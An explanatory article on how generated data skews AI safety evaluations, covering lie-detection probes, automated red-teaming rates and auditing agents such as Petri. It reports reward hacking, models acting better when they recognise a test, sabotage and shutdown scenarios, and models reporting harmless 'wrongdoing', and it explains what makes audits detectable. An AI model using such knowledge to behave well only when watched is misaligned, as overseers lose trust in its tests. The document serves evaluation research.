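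Style is a greater risk when a generator writes only one of the two classes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using up to ten real spam emails and many legitimate ones, then had GPT-4o mini write more spam. Doubling the spam this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. They suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style, and some of the generated emails were also nearly identical. At that point GPT-4o mini had written most of the training spam and none of the legitimate email, so its style helped identify spam in training but not among the real test emails. If GPT-4o mini had also written the test spam, the same probes might have appeared to work very well.

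### Replies the target did not write

Researchers often insert a prewritten reply into the target's side of a conversation and record the target's activations as it processes the reply. They call such text *off-policy*. Because the target did not generate the text, its activations may differ from those it would have while generating a lie itself.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes trained this way. They told the target model, Gemma 2 9B, to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same statement after either instruction, such as a fact about blue whales. The probe learned to distinguish which instruction preceded the statement. It averaged 0.689 on ten datasets of Gemma's own honest and deceptive replies, while probes trained on the evaluation data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

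The wording of the two instructions mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 alternative pairs that targeted different kinds of deception or used different phrasing. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The pair that scored best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, still far below the ceiling. All these probes were trained on inserted text, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the insertion and how much from the simplicity of the facts.

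Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) examined the question more directly in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. According to Checkervarty's summary, they found that the way researchers produce the training data matters much more for some behaviours than for others. It matters most for behaviours, such as deception, that depend on the intent behind a reply rather than on its surface form. For activation oracles, Bauer and colleagues replaced web text with the target's own reasoning in part of the training, which raised the score only slightly, from 0.244 to 0.274 on a scale where 0 is chance.

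### Eight lie detectors under role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Three models played 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each model also answered the same questions while acting as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 replies in total. The researchers count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who regards role-play as sincere within the role would label these replies differently.

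In the first test, each reply follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by noticing the character's prompt. In the second, both the true and the false reply follow the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
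- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the user asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training examples | Own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
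|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
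| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the probes scored well below chance, meaning they usually gave the obedient wrong answer a higher truthfulness score than the disobedient right one. The exception, in the last row, ranked answers backwards on two other tests, so its score of 0.956 does not show that it is reliable. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned to detect rule-breaking, which usually accompanies dishonesty because developers train models to be honest. Such a probe would miss a lie that the target was instructed to tell, and could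 raise a false alarm when the target disobeyed an instruction to lie.

Only two probes scored above 0.88 on both of the first two tests. In their training sets, true and false replies followed the same kind of prompt, so the prompt did not indicate whether a reply was true. Not all of these sets came from a generator, and people who write training examples can introduce the same shortcuts.

### Simple training sets that transfer

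Von Klinski and colleagues' remedy was to train a new probe on elementary facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and included both a false reply that followed the instruction and a true reply that ignored it. The probe scored 0.980 and 0.976 on the two role-play tests, and at least 0.900 with the other two models. It also scored 1.000 on the three other tests, but its training examples were designed to remove the shortcuts those tests check for, and other shortcuts probably remain. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the same three tests but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

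In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also found that simple facts can be enough. Using 31 models told to lie about trivia, they compared a probe trained on facts with one trained on the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues. The median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, was 0.84 with the simple set and 0.81 with the varied one. The better set differed between models. The varied set raised accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B.

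Training on the simple set did not transfer to every kind of lie. When the researchers told a model to assume the user was a woman or a man and to deny knowing the user's gender, the facts probe's score fell to 0.50, chance level. The "Did you lie?" probe, which is trained on the target's own answers, scored 0.85. On 13 models trained to hide a behaviour, the facts probe's median score was 0.52 and the "Did you lie?" probe's was 0.65.

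Part of that last difference comes from the threshold above which a probe reports a lie. Both probes ranked lies above honest replies equally well on the 13 models, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the facts probe's threshold suited these models less. Thresholds can also distort published results. An earlier study reported that the facts probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play test, with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method the study described, and correcting the code lowered the figure to 73.2%.

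## Red-teaming where a weak attacker makes the target look safe

Red-teamers try to provoke faults rather than look for them in existing replies, as a probe does. In *automated red-teaming*, a language model called the attacker writes prompts meant to make the target do something it should refuse, and a judge decides whether each attempt worked. The attacker is therefore the generator. The measure usually reported is the *attack success rate*, which *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) defines as the fraction of attempts that get a model to fulfil a prohibited request.

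Suppose 4 of 200 attack attempts succeed. The 2% success rate could be low because the target resists attacks well or because the attacker is weak.

### How an attacker distorts the rate

An attack may fail because the attacker lacks skill. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports an average success rate of 85% for an attacker trained for red-teaming and 34% for an untrained one. On kinds of goals that were not in its training, the trained attacker succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained one.

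A model with safety training may also refuse to attack. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. If such an attacker succeeded with 40% of the attacks it did attempt, and the evaluator counted refusals as failed attacks, the reported success rate would be 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%. The refusals act as invalid items with a failure rate $q$ of zero.

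Some refusals by the attacker model are hard to notice. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes runs in which Llama 3.3 70B, as the attacker, returned a plain refusal that the software could not process, which stopped the run. In other runs, it followed the required format but never attacked, leaving a long conversation in the log that looks as if the target had resisted attacks.

Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacker to avoid refusals and used it in five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker still refused three times, always against Gemini. It succeeded in two conversations with Claude and one each with Gemini and GPT-5.2, so the refusals may partly explain why Gemini did better than Claude. Their effect was probably small. The paper describes them as a loss of 3 of 10 possible turns, but its averages imply that Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 rounds in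 total. The two models' results also differ by only one conversation.

An attacker can also replace a harmful request with a harmless one. If its task is to make the target write a phishing email, it might ask how to recognise one. The target answers, as it should, but this doesn't test whether it would write the email. In early runs of up to 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker gradually stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights.

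Other invalid attempts raise the attack success rate. For example, some attacks on safety refusals already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate it. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reject these attacks because the reply gives the user nothing substantially new.

Technical failures can look like refusals. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 fully succeeded in 61 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 85. An early draft reported that Claude had refused in 42% of cases, but the logs showed that 39 runs were cut short because Anthropic's service was overloaded. Claude therefore seems to have succeeded in every uninterrupted run. If the target had been another language model, an evaluator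 who missed the interruptions might have credited it with resisting 39 attacks that never finished.

### Judging against the original request

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define success with the original request. The attacker turns a harmful request $P$ into a new prompt $P'$, and the target replies with $R$. The attack succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}(R, P) = \text{true}$$

They leave out $P'$ because the rewriting may change the prompt so much that the judge can no longer match the reply to the attacker's goal.

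In the phishing example, the reply is a list of warning signs. A judge that compares it with $P'$ may record a successful attack because the target complied fully with the prompt, which is a false alarm. If the judge compares the reply with $P$ instead, it finds no phishing email and correctly records a failed attack.

That failure can still make the target look safer than it is, because the target never faced the harmful request. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether $P'$ still serves the original goal, and should exclude attempts that don't from the target's rate. They should calibrate this check against human decisions, because it could also exclude real attacks that disguise their purpose.

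The judge can be wrong even when it has the right request. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* gives the example of a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a clear refusal without them as a successful attack. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether misleading questions made models contradict a source text. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.2% to 15.9%, depending on which of eight models judged its answers.

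### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how the success rate depends on both the attacker and the target. They tested more than 600 pairs drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and a request counted as a success if any try worked. A judge that took no part in the attacks scored the replies. For each pair, they kept the highest success rate from up to four automated procedures.

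The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that their refusals would not affect the results. Some attackers then answered the harmful requests themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer, and needed further training on ordinary instructions. Attempts in the wrong format counted as failed attacks. This makes sense in a study of attackers, but it makes the targets look somewhat safer than they are.

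As a rough measure of capability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Let $a$ be the attacker's score, $t$ the target's score and $r$ the attack success rate, all between 0 and 1. The *capability gap* $\delta$ and the fitted relation are

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(r) = k\,\delta + b$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable than the target. The slope $k$ describes how quickly the rate rises with the gap, and $b$ sets the rate when the two models are equally capable. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target:

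| Target | $k$ | $b$ | Predicted rate at equal capability | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.18 | −4.15 | 2% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 | −0.43 | 39% | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.39 | 0.48 | 62% | 0.63 |
| o3 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 67% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.30 | 2.98 | 95% | 0.81 |

($R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\text{logit}(r)$ that the line explains. The predicted rates follow from $b$. The one for o3 is an extrapolation, because o3 outscored every attacker.)

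More capable attackers did better on average, but the expected success rate for an attacker as capable as its target ranged from 2% to 95%, depending on the target. Four early Llama models, including Llama 2 7B, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models had unusually heavy safety training. The capability gap between attacker and target therefore helps explain why different attackers get different success rates against the same target, but it can't replace a test of the target.

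Take Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 0.41 on MMLU-Pro. Vicuna 7B scores 0.21, so as an attacker it has a gap of −0.96, and the fitted line gives

$$\text{logit}(r) = 1.45 \times (-0.96) - 0.43 \approx -1.82, \qquad r \approx 14\%$$

Qwen 2.5 72B scores 0.62, with a gap of +0.85, and the same line gives an attack success rate of about 69%. An evaluator who used only Vicuna as the attacker would report that six in seven attacks fail, while one who used only Qwen would report that more than two-thirds succeed.

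### One target, several attackers

More recent studies also hold the target fixed and change the attacker. Wallace and colleagues tested attackers against GPT-5.1 on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an outside source, such as a web page, to take control of an AI agent that reads it. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it could not test its attacks on the target first, and better when it could. GPT-Red, an attacker OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further, did best.

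GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 probably have similar general knowledge, so an exam score would miss most of the difference between them. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of the capability gap may not capture this kind of specialised training.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares how well several attackers perform against Google's Gemini 4 Argon when each has the same fixed set of strategies. It concludes that a model's skill at prompt injection probably correlates with its skill in other areas of cybersecurity. If so, cybersecurity tests could be better than general exams for judging whether an attacker is strong enough for an evaluation.

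### Why a low rate is not an upper bound on risk

The 14% in the Llama example measures only what Vicuna 7B could do as the attacker. A stronger attacker might succeed more often against the same target, and someone who wants to cause harm can use the strongest model available. The highest rate from several attackers is more informative, but a better attacker could still exceed it.

More attempts with the same attacker do not solve the problem. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1%, but this covers only further attempts of the same kind by the same attacker. With few attempts, even that attacker's success rate is uncertain. For example, *ACEA* (2026), which tests attacking models against defended targets, reports success rates of 20%, 0% and 20% in three runs of one pairing.

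A weak attacker also tends to miss particular kinds of fault. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red try to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. The two made similar progress in the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled in the harder ones. A developer who fixed every fault GPT-5.5 had found could see GPT-5.5's success rate fall to zero while the harder faults remained.

Old attacks have a similar limitation. Wallace and colleagues reran a collection of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6 and found no real successes. Those attackers had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6, so the result is weak evidence of what people could do if they tried again. GPT-Red could adapt and succeeded in less than 4% of attempts, which is better evidence of resistance. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks from GPT-Red and may be less resistant to a different attacker.

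### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support their conclusions. It likens the problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

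Their remedy is to decide what the rate should estimate before running any attacks. Evaluators have to specify a distribution of harmful requests $D$, a definition of success $s$, and conditions $C$, which include the attacker's resources and information. The quantity of interest is then

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim D}\left[\,s(R, P) = 1\,\right]$$

where $R$ is the reply to an attack carried out under $C$. Two measured rates are comparable if their values of $\alpha$ describe comparable things and each rate is a valid measurement of its $\alpha$.

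The number of tries shows why this matters. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if it worked in any of 392 replies (slightly simplified), while the older one got a single reply. If one reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

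In one experiment, researchers sent Llama 2 7B unaltered requests and sampled 50 varied replies to each. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported a success rate of 31% with one reply each, and 88% for its best attack with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the attack's apparent power could have come from the extra tries.

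The requests also have to be harmful. Of ten requests that the earlier study had classed as political violations, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. Counting an answer to an allowed request as a successful attack is a false alarm.

Definitions of success vary as well. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six approaches to deciding what counts as harmful across 76 red-teaming studies. Even with an agreed definition, a judge can distort a comparison if it makes different errors on different targets. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two targets succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 46% for the first target and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more real successes on the first and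 counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

The attacker is part of the conditions $C$, so two companies that each test their own model with their own attacker have not measured the same thing. The same problem can occur within a single study. *ACEA* acknowledges that it tested one of its four targets with the attacker in a different state, so the differences between that target's results and the others' reflect both the target and the attacker's state.

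### Whether rankings survive a shared weak attacker

A weak attacker makes every rate too low, but an evaluator might still use it to rank targets, since all of them face the same attacker. Ranking worked for reworded instructions, where Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing the invalid ones hardly changed the order. It would also work here if all targets had the same slope $k$ in the fitted relation, because their order would then be the same for every attacker.

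The slopes range from 0.92 to 2.31, so the targets' safety ranking can change with the attacker. According to the fitted lines, Vicuna 7B would succeed 45% of the time against Mistral 7B and 35% against Qwen 2.5 32B. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the attacker, the rates would be 91% and 97%, making Mistral the safer target. But that 6-point gap is only three of the 50 requests, so the fits make a reversal plausible without establishing that it happened.

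Alotaibi and colleagues provide a more direct test. Eight attackers wrote misleading questions for the same two targets, and a success was an answer that contradicted the source text:

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Command R | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 7.5% | 6.7% |
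| Qwen2 72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10.3% | 13.0% |

The larger target looks safer with six of the eight attackers, but the smaller one looks safer with the other two, including Phi-3.5 mini, the most successful attacker. Chance could explain this reversal, because the two targets' 95% confidence intervals overlap for every attacker. The choice of attacker clearly matters more here than the choice of target, since it changes the success rate against the larger target almost eightfold. Phi-3.5 mini is one of the smaller attackers, so general capability does not explain its lead. Some of its questions may have been confusing rather than misleading, which would make part of its success a false alarm.

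Using the same attacker on every target does not guarantee equal treatment either. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker refused only when the target was Gemini. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one target often failed on others, so an attacker developed against one target may make the rest look safer. If an attacker is so weak that every target's attack success rate is close to zero, the results don't give a meaningful ranking of the targets.

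Results from a shared attacker can still be used to rank targets when the differences are large and attackers of different strengths produce the same order. A crossed design, which runs every attacker against every target, shows whether they do. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) comes close to this design. It used three attackers, none of which was also a target, and ran each six times for every combination of task, target and prompt format. The paper acknowledges that its automated attackers may have unknown biases, and all three could share a weakness.

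## Auditing agents that invent scenarios and hunt for hidden behaviour

An *auditing agent*, or auditor, writes the whole situation in which the target model acts, including the target's job, its tools, the files it finds and the people it talks to, whereas a red-teaming attacker writes prompts. Evaluators use auditors to look for faults that may appear only in particular circumstances, such as sabotage by a model working on a company's code. The auditor is the generator here, and every part of the situation it invents can affect what the target does.

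### How Petri works

Anthropic released the auditing tool Petri in October 2025. An audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to test, such as whether the target reports wrongdoing that it discovers at work.
2. The auditor plans a scenario and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.
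3. The auditor plays the user and defines tools for the target. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so the files and emails exist only as text.
4. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. It can also write the beginning of the target's reply.
5. A judge reads the transcript and scores the target for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

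An auditor can change what a scenario tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute used a modified version of Petri to check whether four models would sabotage safety research. Some scenarios were meant to be ordinary research tasks, such as improving a model's mathematics. But the auditor was instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes changed the mathematics task into training a model to solve homework problems instead of teaching. The targets sometimes refused, and someone who saw only the refusal rate might have concluded that they objected to mathematics research.

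The judge made mistakes too. It flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but people who read a subset of them found only false alarms.

Rewinding makes the results harder to count. Suppose the target says it is being tested, the auditor rewinds and rewrites its own message, and this time the target raises no suspicion. The target showed awareness in the first branch but not in the last. Souly and colleagues therefore report awareness separately for the last branch, for any branch, and as an average over branches. The last-branch figure can be too low, because the auditor may just have found a version in which the target didn't mention its suspicion.

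### How an implausible scenario can hide a fault

*Evaluation awareness* means that a target recognises it is in a test. Souly and colleagues found that an auditor without enough guidance could invent suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake tool results and unrealistic users. A target that notices these signs may behave well only because it thinks someone is watching.

Let $w$ be the share of audits that the target recognises as tests, $b_r$ its rate of misbehaviour when it takes the situation as real, and $b_t$ its rate when it recognises a test. The evaluator observes

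$$m = (1-w)\,b_r + w\,b_t$$

The formula for the observed misbehaviour rate has the same form as the one for invalid items in the first section. Suppose a target misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises the test in 60% of a clumsy auditor's audits, the observed rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2%, or 9.2%. If it recognises the test in only 10% of a better auditor's audits, the rate is 18.2%. The clumsy auditor finds about half the misbehaviour rate in the same target, and the whole difference comes from the auditor's writing.

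An artificial story can also make a target look worse. Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, gave them powerful tools and freedom to act, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the organisations' documents. The models sometimes tried to report the organisation even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following familiar story patterns rather than trying to prevent harm.

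Souly and colleagues distinguish *environment-driven* awareness, caused by poor simulation such as a fake-looking file, from *task-driven* awareness, caused by the task itself, such as a sudden chance to sabotage a safety experiment. To separate them, the researchers collected their institute's real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had the auditor re-create the same tasks. Because the tasks matched, any difference a model detected between the real and re-created sessions had to come from the environment.

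An improved version of Petri imitated Claude Code's prompts and tools, and models had trouble telling its re-created sessions from real ones. The most successful model identified the evaluation 62% of the time, while most did worse than chance. But the models still found sabotage scenarios in this environment more test-like than real sessions, so realistic tools did not remove the suspicion that the tasks aroused. Souly and colleagues point out that this does not always invalidate a test, because a target might be just as suspicious of the same unusual task in real use.

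Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to reduce target models' awareness of being tested: a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and more detailed seed instructions. Together they lowered the rate at which Claude models voiced this awareness by a median of 47.3%. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the auditor now placed opportunities for such actions later, among routine material, and that some targets had missed them. The lower rate of misbehaviour was therefore not clear evidence that the targets were holding back.

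### When awareness comes from the target's skill

A target can also recognise a well-written test because it is good at spotting tests. How often it mentions a test is a poor measure of this ability. In the sabotage audits, with visible reasoning, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, the Opus preview was slightly better at telling the audits from real use.

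Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a measure that does not depend on what the target volunteers. A judge reads an audit transcript alongside a transcript of real use and decides which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of these comparisons that the audit wins:

$$W = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the judge prefers the audit}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

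A judge that always spots the audit gives a rate of 0%, and one that can only guess gives about 50%. If the judge is the same model as the target, the rate also indicates how well the target could recognise the audit.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used the measure this way, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor throughout. The win rate was 66% when Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, and 3% with Opus 4.7. Since the auditor stayed the same, the win rate apparently fell because the more capable models were better at recognising its work.

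The transcripts also contain the target's replies, and Haiku's replies might have looked more natural. Kissane and colleagues tested this on a small scale by keeping the judge fixed and changing the target. Changing the target made no notable difference, but changing the judge made a large one. They also varied the auditor, and Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than Haiku 4.5. Awareness can therefore come from the judge or the auditor. Evaluators can separate the two by showing the same audits to several judges, then having one judge compare audits from several auditors.

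Models also sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some real Claude Code sessions as tests. When it and Haiku 4.5 answered harmful requests from real users, each voiced suspicion of a test about 1% of the time. So a target's remark that it is being tested doesn't prove that the auditor wrote the scenario badly.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by giving the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They tested this on *reward hacking*, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but defeats its purpose. The target had to fix a bug, and the user had told it not to change the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The auditor ran ten audits for each of five such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

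The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Sonnet 4.5 may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But the judge still picked out the audit in about two-thirds of the comparisons, so the target may have recognised many of the improved audits too. Fifty audits per condition may also be too few to detect a small change in behaviour. Kissane and colleagues add that some models might act differently only when they are almost certain that a situation is real.

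Realistic materials helped much less when the task looked like a test. In another scenario, the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With the library alone, the win rate stayed near 0%. A more detailed and realistic seed instruction raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it to 19.3%.

More natural user messages did not make whole audits more realistic either. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, the auditor could call a second model that had seen many real user prompts. The auditor described a message, received several versions and sent one to the target. Across 50 audits for sycophancy, the win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to what a message indistinguishable from a real one would get. The win rate for complete transcripts did not improve.

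The judge's reasoning helps explain the difference. The share of transcripts it rejected for unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%, but it still cited tidy narrative arcs and harmful content. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a tidy narrative. A tidy narrative is therefore better evidence of a fault in the auditor's writing than harmful content, which also makes the judge suspicious of real conversations.

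### The fragility of the realism win rate

Menon, working in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, tested the measure itself. The judges compared ten audits with ten real conversations, and each transcript appeared both first and second. When the audit came second, its win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. Sonnet described one transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as a genuine research project when it came second.

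Even with the order balanced, comparing transcripts directly gave different results from scoring them separately. When the judges scored each transcript on its own from 0 to 10, every audit scored below every real conversation. Based on those scores, the audits should have won 0% of the direct comparisons, but they won 28% to 45% with Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% with Opus. The audits all came from one pair of models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

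The target sees only one conversation, without a real one beside it, so a win rate of 32.8% doesn't mean that an audit would fool it a third of the time. The increase from 4.6% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the same judge compared both kinds of audit and Kissane and colleagues found improvements on two other measures. Evaluators who use the win rate should balance the order of the conversations and report the rate alongside such measures, as Menon recommends.

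### What the auditor knows about the behaviour

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how the materials given to an auditor affect the behaviour it finds. They used a small crossed design in which two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested the same two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The audits looked for reward hacking, sycophancy about bad code changes, and compliance with harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks.

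The auditor received either no extra materials, a real codebase, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. The transcripts came with the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it tests. Three models judged each audit on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for reward hacking, from about 20 audits each:

| Auditor | Target | No materials | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
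|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Without extra materials, the average was 1.7 with GPT-5.6 as the auditor and 4.3 with Grok. The targets differed much less, with averages of 2.8 for DeepSeek and 3.2 for Grok. An evaluator with only GPT-5.6's audits would have reported that neither target was prone to reward hacking.

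For sycophancy, the target mattered far more than the auditor. As targets, DeepSeek averaged 6.6 and Grok 2.9, while the two auditors' averages differed by only about 0.4. But the gap between the targets was 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 as the auditor and 5.1 with Grok as the auditor. One auditor may therefore be enough to tell which target is more sycophantic here, but not by how much.

Slater and colleagues tested whether the transcripts taught the auditor about the target's habits, as intended, by giving it only the abstract. This produced most of the increase in reward hacking, so the auditor had apparently learned what kind of situation to build rather than much about the particular target. When the researchers used Kissane and colleagues' seed instructions, which define reward hacking differently, the transcripts no longer raised the scores.

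The codebase lowered reward hacking wherever the rate was high without it. It may have restricted the auditor to less tempting scenarios, or the more realistic setting may have made the target behave better. Judges rated the audits as more realistic in the two pairs where reward hacking fell, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

This seems to conflict with the unchanged rate that Kissane and colleagues found. When Slater and colleagues ran those scenarios with a similar library of codebases, scores fell in three of the four pairs on their own 1-to-10 scale. The changes were not significant when measured with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no judgement. That judgement may have been too coarse to detect a real effect, although the two studies also used different models.

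### Scoring the auditor separately

A low misbehaviour score is informative only if the target had a real opportunity to misbehave. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore added a score for the auditor, called *seed adherence*. A judge reads the seed instruction and the transcript, then rates from 1 to 10 how well the auditor carried out the instruction. The auditor should score high for a good test even if the target behaved well, and lower if it suggested the misbehaviour to a target that was supposed to act unprompted. Evaluators can use low scores to identify invalid audits, in which the auditor never created the opportunity described in the seed, and exclude them from the target's misbehaviour rate.

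The researchers used this score to test a method for making audits more realistic. The auditor drafts its next action, a copy of the target criticises it, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then chooses the version that looks more like real use. With two rounds of revision on each of four drafts, the realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

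An auditor could become more realistic by abandoning the test it was given. For GPT-5.5, seed adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the win rate also rose on seeds where adherence hardly changed, so the drop in adherence does not explain all of the gain in realism.

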